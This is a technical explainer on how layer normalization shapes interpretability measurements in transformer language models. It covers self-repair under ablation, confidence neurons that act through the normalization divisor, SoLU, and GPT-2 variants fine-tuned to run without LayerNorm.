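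They measured the factor for one last-layer head of Pythia-160M, called L11H2, on the 2% of tokens where its DLA was highest.

| Ablation | Tokens on which the factor shrinks |
|---|---|
| Resample | 90.66% |
| Mean | 98.75% |
| Zero | 100% |

Rushing and Nanda chose this head because it shows the effect well, so the percentages may not be typical. They also report that zero-ablating a last-layer head can shorten the stream by around 5%, which gives an $S/S'$ of about 1.05, slightly more than in the last row of the worked example.

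The sign reversal occurs in practice. For another last-layer head of Pythia-160M, zero ablation sometimes raised the correct token's logit even when the head's direct logit attribution was positive. Normalization must be the cause, because no later head or MLP could compensate.

Zero ablation isn't always the most disruptive. All three ablations changed the factor by similar amounts for one last-layer head of GPT-2 small, but zero ablation had a much larger effect than the other two for another head.

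### How much self-repair comes from the factor

Rushing and Nanda estimate that possibly 30% of self-repair comes from the final normalization factor alone. They ablated single heads and added up the changes in the DLA of all later heads and MLPs. They attributed the remaining self-repair to the normalization factor, divided it by the ablated head's DLA on each token, capped the result between 0% and 100%, and averaged. The average was around 30% in many layers of most models.

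This figure is a share of the head's direct contribution, not of the self-repair. The cap also affects it. If the factor offset 60% of the contribution on half the tokens and added 60% to the loss on the other half, the true average would be zero but the capped average would be 30%. Without the cap, a few tokens with tiny contributions produced extreme values that made the average meaningless. Rushing and Nanda point out that the figure could also partly mean that the repair is larger than the head's contribution in 30% of cases. They treat it as a sign that the mechanism exists and is not negligible.

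The estimate covers only the layer normalization before the unembedding. Ablating a head in an earlier layer also changes the divisors that layer normalization uses before later blocks. Any resulting change in those blocks' outputs counts as repair by heads or MLPs, so the total influence of layer normalization could be larger than the estimate.

Much of the remaining repair came from what Rushing and Nanda call anti-erasure. Suppose a head adds 1 to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7. Removing the head also removes the neuron's response, so the logit falls by only 0.3. A few neurons often produced a large share of this effect. In Llama-7B, the most active one offset at least 10% of a head's contribution in over 40% of the cases examined. The softmax inside attention causes another form of self-repair, which Edin and colleagues traced to redundant tokens.

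### Later tests that separate rescaling from real backups

Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, held the normalization factors fixed on the name task in GPT-2 small and still found self-repair, which suggests that rescaling does not cause most of it there. Removing the three name mover heads lowered the logit difference only from 2.57 to 2.29, because eight known backup heads raised their combined direct contribution from 0.57 to 1.68.

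Gong and colleagues looked for such backups by measuring how much more damage ablating a head does after the name movers are removed. With the divisors frozen at their values from the intact model, the known backups kept about 80% of this increase, while the average increase for the other heads fell below zero. The chance that a randomly chosen backup ranked above a randomly chosen other head rose from 94.1% to 98.3%.

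Rescaling accounts for roughly a fifth of the backups' apparent growth, and the rest is a real response to the missing heads. But rescaling also made unrelated heads look like backups. When layer normalization divides by a smaller number, it amplifies whatever a head writes, so removing that head has a larger effect even if its output hasn't changed.

These tests used zero ablation. With normalization recomputed as usual, the same search ranked backups correctly 97.4% of the time under mean ablation and 96.1% under resampling. Avoiding zero ablation therefore gave much of the benefit of freezing normalization, although the three ablations also differ in other ways.

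Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, found that rescaling played a much smaller role when they swapped activations instead of deleting them. They asked language models whether statements were true or false. In each model, they identified one or two neurons that carried much of the verdict, then replaced those neurons' activations with the ones from a matching statement with the opposite answer. Some later neurons that had opposed the verdict began to support it.

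Rescaling multiplies every surviving contribution by the same positive number, so it can weaken or strengthen opposition but can't turn it into support. In Gemma 2 9B, one neuron's contribution on true statements went from −1.42 to +0.47, a change of sign that rescaling can't produce. For the three neurons that Ahmad and colleagues checked in detail, each in a different model, the final normalization factor accounted for at most 4.5% of the change, even when they pushed the verdict neurons four times as far as an ordinary swap.

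The difference from Rushing and Nanda's result comes at least partly from the intervention. A swap replaces one vector with another, so the stream doesn't have to shrink. At the strongest setting, the stream in Qwen2.5 7B became about 12% longer on true statements. Ahmad and colleagues warn that their result does not apply to deletion, where they would still freeze the factor as a control.

They also question whether the later neurons "repair" anything. Within the normal range of activations, the contributions of most of these neurons changed roughly linearly as the verdict signal weakened. The neurons seem to counteract the signal all the time and have less to counteract when it weakens, much like anti-erasure, rather than switching on as a backup. On this view, zero, mean and resample ablation remove different amounts of the signal, and the amount also differs between prompts, so two studies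 can report different amounts of self-repair for the same component without disagreeing about how it works.

A test of rescaling has to match the normalization divisor or freeze it, because controlling only for the size of a change doesn't settle the role of normalization. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) compared block ablation in an image model with changes of the same length that were unrelated to what the block computed. Compensation depended on the block's content, not on the size of the change. But two changes of equal length can affect the stream's length differently. Removing a vector aligned with the stream shortens the stream, while adding a random vector of the same size usually lengthens it slightly.

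### Judging a head's importance

In the worked example, freezing the factor gives a change of −0.30 and recomputing it gives +0.09. Both are correct, and the difference of 0.39 is due to normalization.

Rushing and Nanda regard this kind of self-repair as a side effect of ablation, although they had first assumed that models repaired themselves on purpose. The repair doesn't require a purpose, because the divisor shrinks with the stream. Ablation can also produce activations that no input would. A head may never output zeros in ordinary use, and the later weights have adapted to a stream that includes its usual output.

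However, the head does lengthen the stream in the intact model, which reduces the influence of everything else. Whether this is part of the head's function depends on how its output varies. If the head writes nearly the same long vector on every input, zero ablation mostly measures the effect of removing that constant, which mean ablation keeps. If the head writes a long vector only on certain inputs, the divisor also changes in normal use, and an ablation that freezes the divisor leaves out something the head does. For L11H2, the divisor still shrank on nearly all the selected tokens under mean ablation, so inserting zeros wasn't the only cause of the rescaling.

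The right measurement therefore depends on the question.

| Question | Measurement |
|---|---|
| How much of this logit did the head write? | DLA, with the factor frozen |
| What would the final step give without the head's vector? | Exact direct effect |
| What happens if someone deletes the head from the model? | Zero ablation, factors recomputed |
| How much does the head's information about this input matter? | Mean or resample ablation, factors recomputed |
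| Do later components respond to the loss? | Ablation with all normalization factors frozen |

Ideally, a researcher runs the ablation both with and without frozen LayerNorm scaling factors. When only one run is practical, Rushing and Nanda suggest freezing LayerNorm or avoiding zero ablation. They also mention path patching, which changes a component's output only along chosen paths through the model.

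Self-repair is probably a limited problem for finding circuits, because a few components usually matter far more than the rest and stand out even if self-repair hides part of their effect. Borderline heads are easier to misjudge, since a change of a few percent in the layer normalization divisor can determine whether such a head looks helpful, irrelevant or harmful.

When later components compensate for an ablated layer, freezing the normalization factor can't settle which component is responsible for the answer. McGrath and colleagues ask whether it is the layer that produced the answer in the intact model or the components that would have produced it otherwise. If ablating a layer barely changes the output, the layer may do nothing, or it may do essential work that other components can take over. Ablating the layer together with its suspected backups can distinguish these cases. In the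 name task, Gong and colleagues report that removing the name movers and their backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

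## Neurons that act only through layer normalization

Ablating an attention head changes the layer normalization divisor as a side effect. Some neurons in the last MLP act almost entirely by changing this divisor. They add long vectors to the residual stream without directly moving any logit much, so direct logit attribution gives them scores close to zero. Activations can also mislead: in one experimental architecture, neurons looked unusually easy to interpret, but the LayerNorm after them amplified weak activations that the interpretations left out.

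### Large weights with almost no direct effect

A neuron in the last MLP adds $nw$ to the residual stream, where $n$ is its activation and $w$ is its fixed vector of output weights. In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024), Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues examined the neurons with the largest weights in GPT-2 medium. Training penalizes large weights, so a neuron that has them is probably useful. Neuron 945 in the last layer had the 15th largest weights, but its effect on the logits was the most uniform of any neuron in the model, and softmax cancels a uniform change.

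Entropy neurons, also called confidence neurons, lower a model's confidence in its prediction while mostly leaving the prediction unchanged. When researchers forced up the activation of one such neuron, the final LayerNorm divisor rose sharply and the output probabilities became more even, but the ranking of tokens hardly changed. They named it after entropy, which measures how evenly a distribution spreads its probability.

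Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) worked out how this happens in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*. They studied the unembedding matrix, which in GPT-2 small turns 768 numbers into 50,257 logits. A matrix with more outputs than inputs can let every direction in the residual stream affect some logits. To check whether this one does, they computed its singular value decomposition, which splits the stream into 768 perpendicular directions and gives each a singular value, the factor by which the matrix stretches a vector along that direction.

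The singular values of GPT-2 small's unembedding matrix drop almost to zero around the 755th. The dozen or so directions after that form a near-null space, where even a long vector barely changes the logits. The six confidence neurons that Stolfo and colleagues studied in this model write almost entirely into this space.

### How a longer stream lowers confidence

Let $q$ be everything in the final residual stream except the neuron's output, with both $q$ and $w$ already centred, and let $u_t$ be the unembedding vector of token $t$ with the learned scale folded in. Leaving out $\epsilon$ and the constant offset, the token's logit is

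$$z_t = \frac{u_t\cdot q + n\,u_t\cdot w}{\sigma}, \qquad \sigma^2 = \frac{\lVert q\rVert^2 + 2n\,q\cdot w + n^2\lVert w\rVert^2}{d}.$$

The neuron's direct logit attribution is $n\,u_t\cdot w/\sigma$. If $w$ lies in the near-null space, the attribution is close to zero for every token. But the length of $w$ still contributes to $\sigma$, which divides all the logits.

Suppose three tokens have logits of 4, 2 and 0, and a confidence neuron doubles $\sigma$. The logits become 2, 1 and 0. The top token's probability falls from 0.87 to 0.67, and the other two rise from 0.12 to 0.24 and from 0.02 to 0.09. The order of the tokens stays the same. If the divisor $\sigma$ were frozen, the neuron would appear to do nothing.

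A neuron needs a long output vector to raise $\sigma$ much. If its output is at right angles to the rest of the residual stream, it must be about 1.7 times as long as the rest to double $\sigma$. An output a tenth as long as the rest raises $\sigma$ by only 0.5%. This helps explain why the confidence neurons in GPT-2 have such large weights.

The term $2n\,q\cdot w$ can also be negative, and the neuron may then shorten the stream and raise confidence. Gurnee and colleagues found a neuron in GPT-2 medium whose output weights point almost opposite to those of neuron 945, with a cosine similarity of −0.89. When they forced its activation up, both the divisor and the entropy fell. They also found that raising a confidence neuron's activation sometimes lowered entropy instead of raising it. A negative term could explain this, because a neuron that writes against a large existing component of the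 stream cancels part of that component before the neuron starts to lengthen the stream.

### Separating the two paths

Forcing an activation to an extreme value doesn't show what a neuron does in ordinary use. Stolfo and colleagues therefore replaced each neuron's activation with its average and measured the absolute change in the model's loss over 25,600 tokens of web text. They did this once with the LayerNorm divisor recomputed, which gives the total effect, and once with the divisor frozen, which gives what they call the direct effect. The share that depends on the divisor is then

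$$1 - \frac{\text{direct effect}}{\text{total effect}}.$$

For 100 randomly chosen neurons in GPT-2 small, the two effects did not differ significantly. For the confidence neurons, about 80% of the effect went through the divisor in GPT-2 small, LLaMA 2 7B and Phi-2. The share was only 30–40% in Pythia and Gemma 2B, so the confidence neurons in those models also have a considerable direct effect on the logits.

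These percentages are approximate because both effects are averages of absolute changes. If the direct path raised the loss on a token by 0.02 and the rescaling lowered it by 0.03, the total effect would be 0.01, less than the direct effect alone. The measure works best when the direct effect is small, as it is for the strongest confidence neurons.

Stolfo and colleagues also measured how much of each neuron's output vector lies in the near-null space. In GPT-2 small and LLaMA 2 7B, the neurons with the largest fraction in that space depended most on the divisor. In LLaMA 2 7B, ablating these neurons changed the entropy of the output but rarely the top token.

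It isn't clear why some models have a more pronounced near-null space than others, but dropout may be one reason. Stolfo and colleagues compared two versions of Pythia-160M that differed only in whether they were trained with dropout. The version with dropout had lower singular values in its unembedding matrix, especially among the ten or so smallest. This comparison did not cover the neurons themselves.

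Models can also adjust confidence without using the divisor. In Pythia-410M, Stolfo and colleagues found neurons that raise or lower each token's logit in proportion to the logarithm of its frequency, which moves the prediction closer to or further from the overall token frequencies. Direct logit attribution can detect these neurons because they act directly on the logits.

### What confidence neurons do on real text

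Neuron 2378 in layer 11 (11.2378) is one of the strongest confidence neurons in GPT-2 small. Stolfo and colleagues capped its activation at the average and examined the loss on individual tokens. The neuron slightly raises the loss when the model is right and lowers it when the model is confidently wrong. In one example, the model wrongly predicted that "Mes" would continue as "otherapy", and the neuron's activation reduced the resulting loss. Because these increases and decreases partly cancel, the average change in loss can understate the neuron's effect on individual tokens.

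Neuron 11.2378 is especially active when text repeats. Stolfo and colleagues gave the model 100-token passages twice in a row. During the repeat, the model can predict most tokens by copying, so its entropy drops. Capping the neuron during the repeat lowered the entropy by up to another 70%. For shorter repetitions that occur naturally in web text, the reduction was up to 20%.

The copying depends on induction heads, which attend to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token. Stolfo and colleagues effectively switched off one such head by making it attend only to the first token, and the average activation of neuron 11.2378 fell from about 9 to about 4. When they instead replaced the head's output with its average over repeated text, the activation fell only to about 8. The neuron therefore responds mostly to a general signal that text is repeating, rather than to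 the particular token the head is copying.

### Reading a neuron's purpose from its output weights

Researchers often interpret a late neuron by multiplying its output weights by the unembedding matrix and listing the highest-scoring tokens. This produces a list even if every score is tiny. *Darkness Visible* (Balogh, 2026) assigns roles to neurons in the last MLP of GPT-2 small based partly on their output directions. It describes neurons 2123 and 2910 as pushing predictions towards function words such as "the" and "and", and neurons 584 and 2378 as suppressing wrong candidates. All four are among the confidence neurons that Stolfo and colleagues identified, so promoting or suppressing particular words is probably a minor part of what they do.

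Balogh's ablations fit this reading. A group of five neurons that includes 2123 and 2910 supplied 54% of the output length on the tokens where neuron 2123 fired strongly. Yet setting all five to zero raised perplexity, a measure of prediction error, by only 0.2%. Balogh explains this as a constant offset that the rest of the model overrides. But he also found that removing the group raised perplexity by 2.4% in some contexts and lowered it by 0.4% in others, as expected if the neurons lower confidence. Repeating the ablation with a frozen divisor would help decide between the two explanations.

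### Confidence neurons in newer models

Large weights do not reliably identify confidence neurons in every model. In *Context Copying Modulation*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2025) looked for neurons that write mostly into the near-null space and have little direct effect on the logits. In Llama-3-8B, these neurons had smaller output weights than the others, so a search for large weights would have missed them. How much they lengthen the residual stream also depends on how large their activations get.

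Tighidet and colleagues tested whether the neurons stop models from copying false statements, using prompts such as "Paris is the capital of Italy. Paris is the capital of". In Phi-1.5, they replaced the activations of 12 neurons with their averages. Of the answers that had matched neither the prompt nor the model's own knowledge, 2.5% switched to the prompt's version, compared with 0.3% when they replaced the activations of random neurons instead. Answers based on the model's own knowledge switched in only 0.4% of cases, compared with 0.2% for random neurons. The highest rate of switching to the prompt's version they report for any model is 6.2%, in Llama-3-8B.

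Rescaling can't have caused the switches in Llama-3-8B, because the experiment always took the most likely token, and changing the RMSNorm divisor doesn't change which token is most likely. The switches must come from the neurons' small direct effects on the logits. The results are therefore evidence about copying, but not about the LayerNorm mechanism.

*INTRYGUE* (Kuleshova, Volodichev et al., 2026) examines the confidence of models that answer questions using retrieved documents. Users of such systems sometimes treat high entropy as a warning that an answer is made up. Ablating confidence neurons lowered the entropy of the answers, while ablating random neurons from the same layer hardly changed it. Ablating induction heads reduced the activity of the confidence neurons. Overall, the heads still made correct answers more certain, but the confidence neurons offset part of this effect, so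 an answer copied correctly from a document can look less certain than it should. These ablations don't separate the neurons' effect through the layer normalization divisor from their direct effect.

Training a model to follow instructions often changes how confident it is. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) compared the confidence neurons of models before and after such training and found largely the same neurons, with very similar output weights. It concluded that these neurons can't explain the change in confidence. But the comparison covers only the weights, and a neuron with the same output weights could still fire more or less often after training, which would change the divisor.

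A single entry of the residual stream can also act mainly by changing the number that normalization divides by. Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks*, found entries that are very large on nearly every token in Qwen3-235B, GPT-OSS and DeepSeek-V3. In a model they trained, the learned RMSNorm scale $\gamma$ for such an entry was as low as 0.004, while most others were close to 1. Suppose a stream has 1,000 entries, one equal to 100 and the rest equal to 1. The large entry raises the root mean square from 1 to 3.3, so the division shrinks the other entries from 1 to 0.30. The large entry becomes 30 after the division but only 0.12 after multiplication by 0.004, so someone who looked only at the output of RMSNorm would consider it unimportant.

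Qiu, Huang and colleagues tested whether models need these large values. In a model with 2 billion parameters, capping activations at 100 during training made training fail, and capping them at 1,000 slightly raised the final loss. The caps also affected extreme values on individual tokens, which are tied to attention sinks. In a version that already had gated attention, adding a gate after each RMSNorm reduced the largest activation from 2,800 to 430 and slightly lowered the loss. This suggests that the large values partly serve to rescale the other entries, and that a gate can rescale them instead. Unlike confidence neurons, these entries are large on almost all inputs, so they can't by themselves signal that a particular prediction is doubtful.

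### An activation function designed for interpretability

A confidence neuron can have a large activation and almost no direct effect on the logits. A weak activation can also become important after a normalizer amplifies it. *Softmax Linear Units* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) describes how this amplification complicated an attempt by Anthropic researchers to build a model with more interpretable neurons.

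Many neurons in language models respond to several unrelated things. A common explanation, the superposition hypothesis, is that a network represents more features than it has neurons by spreading each feature over many of them. Elhage, Hume and colleagues tried to discourage this by replacing the usual activation function, GELU, with the softmax linear unit, or SoLU:

$$\text{SoLU}(x) = x \odot \text{softmax}(x).$$

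The softmax runs over the neurons in a layer, so strongly active neurons suppress weaker ones. This shrinks features spread over many neurons, but a feature concentrated in one neuron keeps most of its size.

With SoLU alone, the neurons seemed much easier to interpret, but the models performed like standard ones that were 30–50% smaller. Adding a LayerNorm directly after SoLU made the models perform about as well as standard ones of the same size, from a single layer up to 64 layers and about 50 billion parameters.

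To measure interpretability, some of the researchers looked at text on which a neuron fired strongly, without knowing which model the neuron came from. They spent one or two minutes on each neuron and counted it as interpretable if a single rule explained at least 80% of its strongest activations. In models with 1 to 40 layers, the share of interpretable neurons rose from about 35% to about 60%. In the 64-layer model, it rose only from 33% to 42%. The researchers looked at 60 neurons from each model, so this smaller increase is a difference of about five neurons, which could easily be due to chance.

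SoLU accounted for only part of the improvement. A 16-layer model with the extra LayerNorm but without SoLU scored about halfway between the standard model and the SoLU model.

### What the extra LayerNorm lets through

The evaluators looked at activations before the extra LayerNorm, but the rest of the model receives them after it. LayerNorm cancels the softmax denominator, which is common to all its inputs. Apart from the effect of $\epsilon$,

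$$\text{LN}(\text{SoLU}(x)) = \text{LN}(x \odot e^{x}).$$

Dividing by the softmax denominator therefore changes the activations researchers see without changing what the model computes. The table shows the consequences for a layer with four neurons, leaving out the LayerNorm's learned scale and offset.

| Input | After SoLU | After the extra LayerNorm |
|---|---|---|
| Concentrated: (4, 0, 0, 0) | (3.79, 0, 0, 0) | (1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58) |
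| Spread out: (1, −1, 1, −1) | (0.44, −0.06, 0.44, −0.06) | (1, −1, 1, −1) |
| Both added: (5, −1, 1, −1) | (4.89, 0.00, 0.02, 0.00) | (1.73, −0.58, −0.57, −0.58) |

After SoLU, the largest activation in the spread-out pattern is less than an eighth of the largest in the concentrated one. LayerNorm raises this ratio to more than half and fully restores the original spread-out pattern. When both patterns are present, the concentrated one almost completely hides the other. Elhage, Hume and colleagues suspected that their models use both kinds of feature, with spread-out features taking effect mainly when no concentrated feature is active. They worried that LayerNorm allowed superposition to be "smuggled through" in small activations.

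One researcher checked this on a neuron that seemed to respond to the words "left" and "right", especially for parts of the body. The researcher sorted about a thousand examples by whether they fitted that description. Among weak activations, unrelated examples were much more common after the LayerNorm than before it. The check was informal and not blinded, but the same pattern follows from the algebra.

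Elhage, Hume and colleagues also took the recovery in performance as circumstantial evidence for superposition, since it came once the model could use spread-out features again. But they had originally added the LayerNorm to correct the scale of the activations and make training easier, and either of those effects could also have improved performance.

They still considered SoLU an improvement because it helped them understand many neurons they had made no progress on before, particularly in the first layer. But in a later note they became more pessimistic about their measure of interpretability. A neuron's strongest activations may all fit one description while its weaker ones do not, so an architecture that favours strong activations with a single description can score well without making the neuron as a whole easier to understand. A fairer test would sample activations of every size and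 measure them after the LayerNorm, where the weak ones have their effect.

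## GPT-2 with its layer normalization removed

Confidence neurons act through the final LayerNorm, so they should stop working in a model without one. If layer normalization also causes most of the errors in direct logit attribution and attribution patching, those errors should disappear too. Both predictions can be tested on versions of GPT-2 retrained to run without layer normalization. Heimersheim (2024) retrained GPT-2 small this way in *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning*. Baroni and colleagues extended this to all four sizes, up to GPT-2 XL with 1.5 billion parameters, and then repeated several standard interpretability measurements on the retrained models.

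### Replacing the divisor with a constant

The procedure leaves most of LayerNorm in place. It replaces only the divisor $\sigma(x)$, which differs from token to token, with a constant $\bar\sigma$, the average over a sample of text:

$$\frac{x-\mu}{\sigma(x)}\odot\gamma+\beta \quad\longrightarrow\quad \frac{x-\mu}{\bar\sigma}\odot\gamma+\beta.$$

The right-hand side is a linear map plus an offset, so it folds completely into the next layer's weights.

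Heimersheim had reason to think that a constant might be good enough, because $\sigma$ varies little between tokens at a given point in the network. The exceptions are the first token and end-of-text markers, where $\sigma$ tends to be much larger. But replacing all the divisors at once broke the model irreparably. Its loss (the average of $-\log p$ for the correct next token) became undefined or stayed far above 20, whereas guessing uniformly from GPT-2's vocabulary would give 10.8.

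He therefore removed the divisors gradually while fine-tuning the model on OpenWebText, an open imitation of GPT-2's training data:

1. He started with the LayerNorms in front of the MLPs, one layer at a time.
2. He split the LayerNorm in front of each attention block into two copies, and removed the copy that feeds the queries and keys.
3. He removed the copy that feeds the values, which was more sensitive.
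4. He removed the final LayerNorm.
5. Until then, the first token and end-of-text markers had their own, larger constant. He now removed these exceptions too.

The loss jumped at many of these steps, sometimes to about 20, but recovered as training continued. The whole procedure took about 500 million tokens and two hours on a single GPU.

The same recipe worked for GPT-2 medium, but in the large and XL models the gradients exploded. Baroni and colleagues think the constants no longer matched the spread of the activations. So they updated each $\bar\sigma$ as a running average during fine-tuning instead of computing it in advance. They also added an auxiliary loss that penalizes the difference between the first token's $\sigma$ and that of the other tokens at the final LayerNorm. In GPT-2 small, they removed all 25 LayerNorms between steps 20 and 104 of a 300-step run. Across the four sizes,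 fine-tuning used 0.3% to 1% as much text as the original training.

### The cost in loss

Fine-tuning changes a model even when it keeps its layer normalization, so both studies also fine-tuned control models that kept it. Heimersheim's best model without layer normalization reached a loss of 3.000 on OpenWebText, better than the original GPT-2 small at 3.095. But the control reached 2.966, so removing layer normalization raised the loss by 0.034. On the Pile, a more varied dataset, it raised the loss by 0.050. Heimersheim estimates that a loss difference of 0.05 is equivalent to shrinking the model from 117 million parameters to 93 million.

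Kanavalau, Amo Alonso and Lall (2026), in *Gated Normalization Removal and Scale Anchoring in Pre-Norm Transformers*, used a different method on the same four models. They blended each LayerNorm with a linear map and lowered the weight on the LayerNorm from 1 to 0 in all layers at the same time. The table shows how much each method raised the loss on OpenWebText relative to Baroni and colleagues' controls.

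| Model | Baroni and colleagues, all removed | Kanavalau and colleagues, all removed | Kanavalau and colleagues, final LayerNorm kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | +0.067 | +0.056 | +0.046 |
| Medium | +0.025 | +0.033 | +0.016 |
| Large | +0.014 | −0.001 | +0.004 |
| XL | +0.025 | +0.051 | +0.035 |

Removing layer normalization reduces performance only slightly, and the reduction doesn't grow steadily with model size. With the blended method, all the LayerNorms can be removed at the same time if the change is gradual enough, so Heimersheim's model probably broke because the change was too abrupt.

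However, the XL model of Baroni and colleagues had an average loss of 130 on 10,000 sequences from the Pile, compared with 2.5 for the control. Three sequences caused nearly all of the difference. They contain characters that never occur in OpenWebText, such as certain tabs and page breaks, and the loss on some of the tokens after these characters runs into the millions.

A final LayerNorm makes losses of this size impossible. It gives every vector nearly the same length before the learned scale, which limits how large a logit can get. With a constant divisor, logits have no upper limit, and an unusually long residual stream vector produces unusually large ones. Removing LayerNorm doesn't always cause such large losses, though. The fully normalization-free XL model of Kanavalau and colleagues had a loss of 2.65 on the Pile.

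### Direct logit attribution becomes exact

Direct logit attribution (DLA) freezes the normalization factor, so it differs from a component's exact direct effect. Baroni and colleagues measured this difference for GPT-2 small's attention heads on a filtered version of the Pile. They divided the average absolute difference between the two scores by the average size of the direct effect.

| GPT-2 small | Error of DLA |
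|---|---|
| Original | 49% |
| Fine-tuned, LayerNorm kept | 58% |
| Fine-tuned, LayerNorm removed | 0% |

The zero follows from the definitions. For a final stream $r$, a component's output $c$ and a token's unembedding vector $w$ (with the centring and learned scale folded in), a constant divisor gives

$$\text{DE}(c) = \frac{w\cdot r}{\bar\sigma}-\frac{w\cdot(r-c)}{\bar\sigma} = \frac{w\cdot c}{\bar\sigma} = \text{DLA}(c).$$

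Any other result would have meant a bug in the code. The informative figures are the 49% and 58%, which measure how far DLA is from the direct effect in models with layer normalization. But they are averages over all heads, so they don't show how often the error would change which heads look most important.

In the altered model, the component scores add up to the logit (apart from constant offsets), and each score is also the exact direct effect of removing its component. In the original GPT-2, a researcher has to choose between these two properties.

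### Attribution patching does not improve

Nanda had said that LayerNorm caused much of attribution patching's error on the residual stream. Baroni and colleagues tested this on the residual stream before each block of GPT-2 small. They used 480 prompts from the name task and compared the method's estimates with the results of actual activation patching, scored by normalized logit difference.

For each layer, they summed the absolute errors over all token positions, then subtracted the total for the model without LayerNorm from the control's total. A positive difference would mean that removing LayerNorm helped. The average difference across layers was −0.026, with a standard deviation of 0.082. If the 12 layers were independent, the standard error would be about 0.024, so the average is roughly one standard error below zero.

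Baroni and colleagues had expected an improvement, but they now think the other nonlinear steps, such as the attention softmax and the MLPs, are the main source of error. If so, much of relevance patching's success on the residual stream may come from its altered MLP gradients rather than from the frozen LayerNorm factor.

The test doesn't completely rule out LayerNorm as a source of error in the original model. Fine-tuning could have made the remaining layers more nonlinear as they took over some of LayerNorm's function, and the error this added would hide any improvement from removing LayerNorm. But the estimates were very similar in the altered model, the control and the original, so there is no sign of a large effect in either direction.

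### The first token loses its length but keeps much of its attention

In GPT-2 medium, an attention head in layer 3 lengthens the first token's residual stream vector from about 500 to 3,600, nearly ten times the length of other tokens' vectors. Without LayerNorm, the first token's vector stays between about 300 and 500 in every layer.

In a model with a constant divisor, such a long vector would make the input to every later block several times larger than usual, so training should discourage it. The auxiliary loss also discourages it directly, but Baroni and colleagues saw the same change in runs without that loss.

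The attention sinks mostly survived. The share of heads that put at least 30% of their attention on the first token fell from 55.3% in the original GPT-2 medium to 45.3% in the altered model. Fine-tuning could account for some of the fall, since the comparison is with the original model, not the control. Either way, most sinks don't depend on the first token having an unusually long vector. This fits the explanation that sinks form because softmax makes the attention weights sum to one, as it still does in the altered model.

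### Confidence neurons stop working

Baroni and colleagues identified the same leading confidence neurons in the original, control and normalization-free versions of each GPT-2 model. In GPT-2 medium, they replaced the activations of the top three neurons with their averages over 1,000 sequences. This lowered the output's entropy by more than 3% in the original model but changed the loss by only 0.1%. In the model without layer normalization, neither the entropy nor the loss changed.

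The neurons' output weights have kept the same pattern, so only the divisor is missing. This is strong evidence that the neurons worked through the final LayerNorm, and it agrees with the frozen-divisor experiments of Stolfo and colleagues.

In the control, fine-tuning with LayerNorm in place also weakened these neurons considerably, and Baroni and colleagues have no good explanation for this. So the difference between the original and altered models overstates what removing LayerNorm did, although only removal brought the effect to zero.

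### The altered models are overconfident, but the cause is unclear

One would expect a model without confidence neurons to be overconfident. In GPT-2 medium, the average entropy fell from 2.86 with LayerNorm to 2.53 without it. The calibration error, which is the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy, rose to 0.034. The first version of the study gives the original model's error as 0.0019, with a 95% interval of 0.018 to 0.020. That estimate can't be right, since it lies outside the interval. If the correct value is 0.019, as the interval suggests, the error slightly less than doubled, whereas the printed figure implies an eighteenfold increase.

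In GPT-2 XL, removal did much less.

| GPT-2 XL | Entropy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.396 | 0.022 |
| Fine-tuned, LayerNorm kept | 2.358 | 0.022 |
| Fine-tuned, LayerNorm removed | 2.381 | 0.025 |

The XL model without layer normalization is slightly less well calibrated than the control, but its entropy is higher, so the removal did not make it more confident overall. Its entropy is lower than the original model's, but that difference must come from the fine-tuning.

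In GPT-2 small, Baroni and colleagues also tried to imitate the removal of layer normalization by ablating the top three confidence neurons in the control model. This brought the control's entropy to about the level of the model without layer normalization, but the two models' losses still differed by 0.06. The researchers conclude that disabling these neurons does not fully explain the gap.

Kanavalau and colleagues offer another possible cause. With a final LayerNorm, lengthening the last residual stream vector $h$ doesn't change the loss. Without one, and leaving out constant offsets, the loss $\ell$ changes with the length of $h$ according to

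$$h\cdot\nabla_h \ell = \sum_i p_i z_i - z_y,$$

where $y$ is the correct token. If $y$ has the highest logit, the right-hand side is negative, so training can lower the loss simply by making $h$ longer and the prediction more confident. In small models that they trained on simple children's stories, the logits grew rapidly once the final normalization was gone. An extra loss that held the size of $h$ near a fixed target largely prevented this.

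However, the sign reverses when the correct token's logit is below the average, so confident mistakes have the opposite effect. Whether a model is overconfident on new text therefore depends on which effect is larger. In slides from April 2026, Baroni and colleagues still list the overconfidence as an open question.

### Whether the original model needs layer normalization

Baroni and colleagues have become more cautious about their main conclusion. In the first version of their paper, from July 2025, they concluded that layer normalization "cannot play a substantial role in language modeling". By September, they wrote only that it is not essential for comparable performance. In the ICLR 2026 version, they limited this claim to "these models" and changed the title to *Small Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*.

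The experiments show that GPT-2 can learn to work without layer normalization, but they don't show that the original model doesn't use it. The original model breaks when constants replace all its layer normalization divisors, and its confidence neurons clearly depend on the divisor in the final layer normalization.

Heimersheim argues that successful removal also supports the common practice of freezing normalization factors during an analysis, because little important behaviour seems to depend on them. This is reasonable but indirect, since either method can work well where the other fails. Freezing uses each token's own factor from the actual run, so the output is exactly right until the researcher changes something. Removal uses one constant for all tokens and then retrains the weights to suit it.

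It is also uncertain how far findings about an altered model apply to the original. Heimersheim raises this concern, though he is somewhat encouraged that other interpretability tools have transferred between related models. The evidence from GPT-2 is mixed. The confidence neurons are the same in both models but have no effect in the altered one, and the first token's vector is completely different. Someone who finds a circuit in the altered model would need to check it in the original before drawing conclusions about that model.

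Heimersheim doesn't expect companies to remove layer normalization from their products, since a loss difference of 0.05 is large by their standards. But his main aim is to understand any capable language model completely, and a GPT-2 without layer normalization would be enough for that.

### Larger models and formal proofs

Even GPT-2 XL is small by current standards. Baroni and colleagues began adapting the procedure to the Pythia models but ran out of time, and in their 2026 slides they left open whether it works beyond GPT-2 XL. Later studies have not used larger models either. The largest model Kanavalau and colleagues used was GPT-2 XL, and the models they trained from scratch had at most 30 million parameters.

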